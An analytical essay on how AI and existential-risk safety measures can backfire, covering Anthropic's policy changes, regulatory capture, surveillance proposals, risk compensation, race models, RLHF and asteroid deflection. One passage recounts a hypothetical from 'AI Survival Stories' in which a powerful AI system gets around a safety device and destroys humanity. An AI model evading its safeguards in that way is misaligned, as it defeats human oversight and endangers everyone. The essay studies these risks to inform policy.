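Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it gave up the pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its stricter security standard had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from many people getting around the model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing it. That may well be right, but it is awkward for a company to relax a standard just as it starts having to meet it.

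The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic argued that other developers might not stop if it did. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in a post on the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models had arrived by the end.
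- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered keeping the pledge and defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

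The new policy keeps a conditional version of the pause. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has fallen behind them. Neither condition applies in a close race with competitors that lack strong safeguards.

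Critics took the change as proof that Anthropic had kept its promise only while doing so was easy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reflects that view in its title. The timing gives them some support, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the others could also make Anthropic's argument, and presumably they all think so. A board member quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep does little to reassure anyone else.

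I think the argument about competitors is sound if a pause would just hand the lead to someone worse. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Its original pledge was a bet that governments and other companies would act before the company had to honor it, and they didn't.

The policy still seems to have achieved something. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic is judging its own work, and it is uncertain what would have happened without the policy. The new policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, though Anthropic chooses them. Anthropic's models in February 2026 did not yet require a review. By late May, Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy.

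### Telling capture from sincere support

Some of these voluntary policies have since become law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and has said that its own policy was meant to encourage such laws. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that a company may support such laws out of self-interest, because making its existing practice compulsory forces its competitors to bear the same costs.

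Both explanations predict that the company will support the bill, so its support isn't evidence for one over the other. Better evidence would be whether the company has to do anything new, who decides whether it has complied, and whether it would still support the bill if amendments made it stricter. Its private lobbying also matters, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies favour AI regulation in public but are much less keen in private.

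California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors of AI systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors who check compliance with state law must register by 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their judgement. Auditors can also seek a voluntary government credential.

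However, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and a developer that does so may gain some protection if its AI later causes harm. A company that wanted credit for being audited without the obligation would ask for roughly this. Auditors might benefit too, because a register can keep newcomers out of a profession. Occupational licensing was one of Stigler's examples.

That is only a suspicion, and there is evidence against it. The day after signing these laws, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*). So legislators could require audits of technology companies when they wanted to. They may have left compulsory audits out of SB 813 and AB 1405 because nobody yet knows how to audit for catastrophic risk, or because there are too few auditors.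 On September 18 Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the leading companies. If a company supported voluntary audits and then fought that proposal, its earlier support would look less sincere.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is easier for companies to accept. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree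 on standards among themselves.

The industry accord fails most of the tests for sincere support, because its backers set the standard and face no penalty under it. But it may still be better than nothing, and even a company that wanted strict regulation would have had little reason to refuse to sign. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Since the government already favored that approach, it is hard to say how responsible the companies are for the accord's weakness.

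Whether a weak rule is worth having depends on what it replaces. Suppose a strict law would cut existential risk by 0.2 percentage points but has a 10% chance of passing, while a version that companies support would cut it by 0.04 points and has an 80% chance (these numbers are also invented). The expected reduction is 0.02 points for the strict law and 0.032 for the weak one, so weakening the law to gain the companies' support is worthwhile. But if passing the weak law satisfies the public and removes the chance of a stricter one later, pursuing the strict law could easily be better. Under the accord, its measures might one day become law, so either outcome is possible.

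The administration has since created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the October 4 announcement, or about the start of February 2027. Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that consultation before the report could matter more than any later argument over its wording.

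### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Governments can also use safety efforts for their own ends, and the danger grows with the powers people give them. Bostrom made the best-known case for giving them very large powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

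His leading example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, which was lucky, because nobody knew in advance that physics would make them so hard to build. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, some of the world's billions of people would do it. He also considers technologies that would reward a state for striking first, technologies whose small individual harms add up to a catastrophe, and experiments that go wrong in ways nobody expected.

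Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably stop states from harming each other, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. Bostrom thought it unrealistic to stop technological development entirely or to change everyone's motives. This leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals before they act, and global governance, to stop states.

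In the extreme version of the surveillance system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Artificial intelligence would screen the recordings, and "freedom officers" could send help or police. Bostrom discusses the danger that a tyrant would take over such a system. He presents the argument for building it as conditional on the existence of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

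Any estimate of how the tags affect existential risk should include the danger of abuse, because permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. If the tags reduced the risk from homemade weapons by two percentage points, a 2% chance that the officers' employers would make themselves permanent rulers would cancel the benefit. Nobody has a good estimate of either number.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

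Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think the study of existential risk is especially open to this kind of abuse. They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that people will develop into something better than human, the view that a world with more happy lives is always better, and the view that our effects on the distant future can matter most. They find this approach in the field's best-known works, starting with Bostrom's, and think few people outside the field share it.

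One of Bostrom's definitions counts never reaching an advanced stage of technology as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that this creates a trap in which humanity must either develop dangerous technologies and then put everyone under surveillance to survive them, or stop developing them and suffer a catastrophe by definition. They see a ban or moratorium on particular technologies as the obvious way out, and complain that the field dismisses it too quickly.

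Cremer and Kemp expect rulers to exploit the fear of extinction. A government that presents a threat as an emergency can set aside ordinary law and escape oversight, and it can justify more extreme measures when the threat is larger. Cremer and Kemp call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions broadly underpinned the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. Rulers can use ideas about existential risk without believing them, and for purposes the scholars who developed them did not intend. Cremer and Kemp compare this to Marx, who did not intend communism to justify Stalin.

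They also doubt that the powers would work. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because governments that were coping badly might also have used more of them. Their stronger argument is that the main creators of these hazards, which are armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, would also run the surveillance. The Soviet Union, for example, used its excellent surveillance system to keep Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, secret.

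Their worry about influence also applies to the researchers. The field is small, mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depends heavily on a few very rich donors. Yet its ideas had already reached the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister. A group like this could persuade a government to take a risk with everyone's lives that most people would reject.

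Cremer and Kemp propose democracy as the remedy. Citizens' assemblies would deliberate about which risks are worth taking, surveys would record what the wider public wants, and policy recommendations from the field would need ordinary citizens' approval. They argue that the future of humanity belongs to everyone, that diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of experts, and that voters will veto plans that might get them killed. They point out that democracies are less likely to go to war, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

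Porter and Gibbons' doubts about democracy directly challenge this. If most voters have no reason to learn about remote risks, asking more of them won't help. But citizens' assemblies avoid much of this difficulty, because a few hundred people with time and expert briefings do have a reason to learn. Porter and Gibbons' lottocracy would also choose its members by lot, so the two papers arrive at fairly similar institutions even though they start from opposite opinions of democracy.

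The veto looks less dependable. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act as an example of a dangerous emergency law, and the elected Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1. They would probably reply, fairly, that six weeks of fear after the September 11 attacks do not count as deliberation, but the veto would have to work in emergencies. Whoever chooses an assembly's question and the experts who brief it could also influence its decision.

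The claim about diverse groups rests partly on a theorem and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions and that we can learn little about real groups from it. The other two reasons don't depend on the theorem.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that they turn Bostrom's conditional argument into a proposal, and reply that he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications and promoted it in a TED talk. I think the more serious difficulty is that bans need enforcement too. Cremer and Kemp cite the treaty against weather modification in war, which seems to have held, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme. If people could make nuclear weapons in their kitchens, a ban would fail without searches, and enough searches to enforce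 it would look a lot like preventive policing. Their case is much stronger for technologies that need large factories or laboratories, because inspectors can watch a few sites and leave everyone else alone.

### Donors, researchers and charities

Charities don't sell dangerous products, but they need money and usually report on their own success. Cremer and Kemp list the field's funding sources up to 2021. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI (not all of them existential) and $99 million for biosecurity. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

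Some of these donors also have a stake in the industry the researchers study. Musk runs xAI and signed the White House accord, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. These ties don't show that either man has influenced a finding. They may have invested in AI because they worried about it, and a field that refused such money would have had very little funding.

Donors can shape a field without asking anyone to change their mind. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already agree with them. If half of all researchers favour slowing a technology and half favour developing it carefully, and donors fund only the second group, the field will lean towards development even if every published paper is honest. Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews, more than donations to politicians did.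 One researcher recalled asking a group of people at a conference who were all very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

Cremer and Kemp published a paper criticising the field while working at two of its institutes, so dissent was possible. But in an accompanying forum post, they wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose funding for criticising the field's leading figures. Researchers who expect donors to punish such criticism will keep quiet, whether or not the donors would actually do so.

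A charity that judges its own impact can easily count its meetings with ministers or its mentions in official reports, but these measure influence, as they would for a lobbyist. If the advice was mistaken, more meetings did more harm. Staff may also lose their jobs if they conclude that their programme achieved nothing.

Anthropic's policy sensibly holds that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Charities could do the same and have someone outside their donors' circle assess their work. But in a field with one dominant funder, most people qualified to assess the work would have received money from that funder or would hope to.

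## Safety measures that lead others to take more risk

Even if politicians and lobbyists don't weaken a safeguard and it works as intended, it can achieve little because people respond by being less careful. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Scott Sagan, for example, worries that people take chances when they trust a backup.

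### When compensation becomes a backfire

Total risk depends on how much of a dangerous activity people do and how dangerous each unit of it is:

total risk = amount of activity × risk per unit of activity

If a new brake halves the risk of death per mile, deaths increase only if people drive more than twice as far. If they drive 50% further, deaths still fall by a quarter. A measure that removes 90% of the risk per mile reduces deaths unless driving increases at least tenfold, but an 11% increase is enough to cancel the benefit of one that removes 10%. Measures are therefore most dangerous when people trust them a lot but they do very little. Drivers may also respond by going faster or following more closely, which has the same effect as driving further.

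Risk compensation can be reasonable. A driver who uses better brakes to get home sooner gains time, and may value it more than the extra safety. It is a bigger problem when the person who gains from the extra risk isn't the one who bears it. Fast driving also endangers pedestrians, and taking more existential risk endangers everybody.

### Evidence from seat belts

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of car safety rules. Since the 1960s, regulators had required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Peltzman projected how many people would have died without the rules and found that about as many had died with them. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and more non-fatal accidents had happened, as one would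 expect if drivers felt safer and took less care.

Later research on seat belt laws mostly contradicts him. American states passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, since belts don't protect them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant evidence of such an increase. Laws that let the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced the death rate of people in vehicles by 5.9%, and weaker laws reduced it by 4%. But wearing belts saved significantly fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had assumed.

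Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. They found that the stricter laws cut deaths in vehicles by 5 to 9%. In one version of the analysis, the reduction was about 5% in a law's first year and nearly 9% after four years or more, so the benefit did not fade as drivers got used to their belts. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists mostly stayed the same. However, when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed significantly more of these deaths after a state replaced a weak law with a strict one. Drivers may therefore have taken more risks, but not enough to cancel the laws' benefit to people in vehicles, because the fall in those deaths already includes the effects of any change in driving.

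Other safety measures may increase risk-taking more than seat belts do. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet, and those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest because their drivers took less care. Better brakes let a driver go faster with the same control, while a seat belt only helps in a crash. Much AI safety work is more like the brakes, because a developer with better control over a model can sell it for more uses.

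### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further than Peltzman and argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures for AI make things worse. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip, but she would then fall from higher up and might die instead of breaking a few bones, so a bystander should refuse to give it to her.

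The argument about AI has four premises:

- Certain Failure. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- Getting Worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- Comparison. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
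- Common Decency. If we expect an act to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

The premises are about averages, so occasional exceptions don't matter. A higher fall is worse for the climber on average, even though the harm also depends on whether the climber lands on spikes or pillows. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead anyone to build a more dangerous one.

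Cappelen and his co-authors discuss three replies: optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny Certain Failure, because they think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They need more than rarer accidents, since a rarer accident comes later, when AI is more powerful. If the possible damage has no limit, safety has to become almost perfect. Cappelen and his co-authors give three reasons to doubt that it can:

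- Bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends on fallible parts, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, and these can only become so reliable.
- The perfection barrier. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the one before, much as hitting the middle of a bullseye is harder than hitting the board. Causing damage takes no such precision.
- Equilibrium fluctuation. Powerful AI could help to build safeguards, but even if safety and danger kept pace on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a late lapse would be worse than an early one.

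Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. This strategy targets Getting Worse. Cappelen and colleagues respond that limiting damage runs into the same three obstacles, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling them would take extraordinary precision. Mitigation can also delay a failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles on the cliff might be worth providing, because the climber could grab one as she fell.

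Holists also consider what happens after the first failure. Some think a worse first failure would teach people more, and others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors find the first view implausible and the second too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

One version of holism uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is obviously right. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that AI is less predictable than this terrorist. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI that seemed safe might attract more funding and make the final disaster happen sooner.

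### Does the anti-safety argument succeed?

The argument needs no numbers because it assumes Certain Failure. Suppose a first failure has a 2% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe if AI is still weak, and a 10% chance if AI has become powerful. If a failure is certain, a safety measure that only delays it raises the risk from 2% to 10%. But if the measure also has a 90% chance of preventing failure altogether, the risk drops to 1%. With these invented numbers, the measure reduces risk if its chance of preventing failure altogether is above 80%, which is the same kind of condition as the one for driving.

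But the argument depends more on Getting Worse. The climber's early fall protects her only because she stops climbing. AI developers could repair the fault and carry on from where they were, and the early accident would then add a disaster without preventing the later one. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that their reasoning applies to each climb separately, but this works only if each climb starts from the ground. They also classify holism as a challenge to the Comparison premise, but the terrorist example counts against Getting Worse, because saving the village makes the first attack bigger and the world better.

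The argument therefore depends on an early accident stopping, or at least slowing, AI development. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety device that stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets around the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development. They infer that preventing accidents has a hidden downside and recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident into a ban. In their published response to critics, they emphasise that this doesn't support causing accidents.

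Accidents do not reliably end the use of a technology. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italy closed its nuclear power stations, but France went on building new ones. A ban on AI would also have to cover every country able to build it, and *AI Survival Stories* itself lists the race between developers as an obstacle.

The closest published replies to the anti-safety argument address a different paper, *AI Survival Stories*. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) claims that this paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom also wrote the anti-safety paper, answered that they had never called the chance of aligning AI with human values extremely low. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves Certain Failure without much support.

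In comments on a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' anti-safety paper, one reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure campaigners want, pausing or halting development. That would be like calling the climber down, and the argument is no reason to oppose it. Another commenter noted that developers are rushing ahead without any promising way to align their systems. If the climber will go up with or without chalk, refusing her chalk won't keep her near the ground, which weakens the Comparison premise.

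Together, these objections refute the argument as a general case against AI safety. It still applies to a measure that prevents small accidents, does little about large ones, and leads people to build more powerful systems.

### Racing to the precipice

Competition gives developers a reason to respond to added safety by moving faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

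A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means ability matters more in the race and skipping precautions helps a team less.

The simplest version has n teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Suppose one of them drops a small amount x of its precautions. Its chance of winning goes up by x/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to its own risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

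s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. These formulas give the following risks, where each row after the first changes one thing.

| Case | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
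| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in all of these cases. (More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own ability and ability matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to win.)

Information about teams' abilities also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes chances. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, but if its lead is small, it has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Public information can still be less risky than private information. With an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's ability than when they know only their own.

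The result about information assumes a single race in which the teams can't make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several later models in which developers can adjust their speed as they go. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies share the risk of a disaster and decide how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. So secrecy may do harm when rivals are trying to cooperate, even if it helps when they can't.

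### Can safer technology raise the risk?

Armstrong and his co-authors treat the technology as fixed. Their model can be extended to safer technology by assuming that a technical advance multiplies the chance of disaster by some number k at every level of precautions s, making the winner's risk k(1 − s). The results below are for two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's, with enmity and µ both equal to 1.

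| Danger at a given level of precautions | Precautions each team takes | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original (k = 1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% lower (k = 0.8) | 0.25 | 60% |
| One third lower (k = 0.67) | 0 | 67% |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 0 | 50% |
| One quarter (k = 0.25) | 0 | 25% |

In this race between two AI teams, a modest improvement in safety increases the overall risk. Skipping a precaution now adds less risk, so both teams skip more of them, stopping only when their own AI is so unreliable that winning is worth less. Once they have dropped every precaution, any further improvement reduces the risk. An advance would have to cut the danger by more than half to leave the world better off.

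Safety measures backfire in this way only if winning matters a great deal, skipping precautions helps a team win, the teams still have precautions to drop, and they cannot agree to keep them.

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which developers divide their resources between safety and performance. Higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe, so better safety techniques can lead developers to pursue so much extra performance that the risk of disaster goes up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two companies can also race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

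Teams have more reason to skip precautions when a technology is more forgiving of carelessness, but less reason when the precautions slow them down less. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, halving the slowdown from a precaution is equivalent to doubling µ, and it lowers the risk for the two teams from 50% to zero.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses mostly on reducing what developers give up when they take precautions. It recommends making safe designs perform better and measuring the drawbacks of precautions under realistic conditions. For example, developers should find out how much performance they lose by requiring an AI to reason in a form people can read. It adds that some design choices may improve both safety and performance. Developers would adopt those even in a race.

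Real people may not respond to risk as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If people in a race pay more attention to their position than to the level of risk, safer technology may not make them much more reckless, but news that a rival is ahead could. However, the participants were playing a game, with neither billions of dollars nor a national rivalry at stake.

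### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Some safety research directly speeds up AI development. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, warns that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate, and that people working on safety should take care not to increase the risks from more powerful systems. Researchers can also mistake capability gains for progress on safety, since some safety benchmarks largely measure capability.

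The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from an AI model and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to teach AI goals that nobody knows how to write down. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

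The method was also commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose release that November set off a rush of investment in AI.

Critics think this acceleration did more harm than the method's safety benefits justified. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, defended the work in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers had to get the simplest approach working before they could study how it fails. He also thought that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, so holding the method back would have gained little time. This second argument is plausible because training a model on well-written example conversations already provides much of what a usable chatbot needs.

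The size of the safety benefit is also uncertain. RLHF made models more polite and less likely to help with obvious crimes. But according to *AI Survival Stories*, while RLHF may make models easier to use, it is doubtful that it offers a long-term way to prevent the destruction of humanity. If that's right, RLHF's lasting value for reducing existential risk lies mainly in what researchers learned from it, and they might have learned much of this from smaller experiments that never became products.

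Making AI easier to control can also help people who want to misuse it. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that this makes progress on alignment likely to be harmful overall. Kirk-Giannini doubts this conclusion in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. Yum's argument wouldn't apply to work that helps developers recognise a dangerous model without making any model more obedient.

### Laboratories founded out of concern for safety

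Fear of AI helped create three of the companies that now lead its development. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century". Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in the company. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

The founders of OpenAI did not trust Google with AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI with others that December. Anthropic's founders fell out with OpenAI's leadership and started their own company in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

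In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, this pattern appears to increase risk, because each departure added a team and probably some enmity. When enmity and µ are both 1 and teams know nobody's ability, including their own, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. A third team that took complete precautions would not raise the risk, but if the other two kept their precautions at 0.5, it would win only about 4% of the time and lower the risk only to 48%. So a careful laboratory needs to influence its rivals, perhaps by setting an example that they follow, as Anthropic seems to have done with its safety policy.

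There is good evidence for the founders' main defence, that others would have built the same systems anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so holding Claude back gained almost no time.

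But OpenAI, the company that filled Anthropic's place, was also founded out of concern for safety. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about the chatbot's mistakes. It hurried out a competitor only after ChatGPT succeeded. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited much longer, and investors would have had less reason to invest heavily in other companies.

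The claim that others would have built powerful AI anyway is therefore more convincing than the claim that they would have built it just as soon. Nobody can say how much the founders sped up its development, but a year or two seems possible. Whether they made a catastrophe more likely depends on what governments and researchers would have done with the extra time, and on whether the companies leading in their place would have been more careless.

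## Protective tools and warnings that create new dangers

Some protective tools are dangerous however carefully people handle them. Equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and researchers who want a vaccine against a deadly virus usually have to keep the virus in a laboratory. Policymakers call such tools and knowledge "dual use" because they can both protect and harm. Warnings can also do harm, because someone looking for a weapon may hear them.

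### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In the early 1990s, some American weapons scientists wanted to use nuclear explosions to deflect threatening asteroids. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro answered that this technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they estimated that globally catastrophic impacts occur roughly once every 500,000 years, or about a one in 5,000 chance per century. They had no figure for the chance of deliberate misuse, but thought it was "probably much higher".

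If an asteroid deflection system stopped every impact and had no other effect, it would lower the risk by one in 5,000 per century. A one-in-500,000 chance of misuse per year would cancel that gain if a deliberate impact were as bad as a natural one. It is hard to be confident that tyrants, fanatics and careless technicians together pose a smaller risk than that.

Sagan and Ostro wanted to start searching for asteroids immediately but build a deflection system only if the search found one on a collision course. The search would cost about $300 million and probably give decades of warning, so waiting to build the system would add almost no risk. But the search would also help an attacker find an asteroid to steer into Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids whose orbits cross Earth's, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to be steered into it. With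 a full list of about 2,000, an attacker might have to wait only a few years.

Comets may account for up to a quarter of the serious danger. Those from the outer solar system give only a few months' warning, which is too little time to build a defence after finding one. However, Sagan and Ostro thought stopping these fast comets was beyond the world's means, so building an asteroid defence early would have done little about them. Surveys have now found nearly all the largest asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century, so having a defence ready is even less useful today.

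Misuse may also be much less likely than Sagan and Ostro feared. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for philanthropists, argues that an asteroid is a poor weapon because an attack would take at least months, other countries could watch it coming, and a large enough asteroid would devastate the attacker's country too. Even a cult that wanted to kill nearly everyone would find other weapons of mass destruction cheaper.

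Founders Pledge correctly adds that defenders have an advantage, because an attacker has to hit Earth while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. This helps only if the defender also has a deflection system, so it is a reason for several countries to build one. Sagan and Ostro considered spreading the technology among many countries so that one could counter another, but they dismissed the idea as "wildly unrealistic" and wanted nobody to build the technology yet.

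The argument about cheaper weapons is stronger because it holds whoever owns the technology. It shows that misuse is unlikely, but natural impacts are extremely unlikely too. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord writes that a self-inflicted impact is very improbable but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Founders Pledge expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could bombard Earth without harming itself.

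Even a good-faith attempt to deflect an asteroid can endanger people, because too weak a push may move the impact from one country to another that was previously safe. Papers in *Acta Astronautica* and other space journals have discussed this problem for years, and *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls it the "Real Deflection Dilemma".

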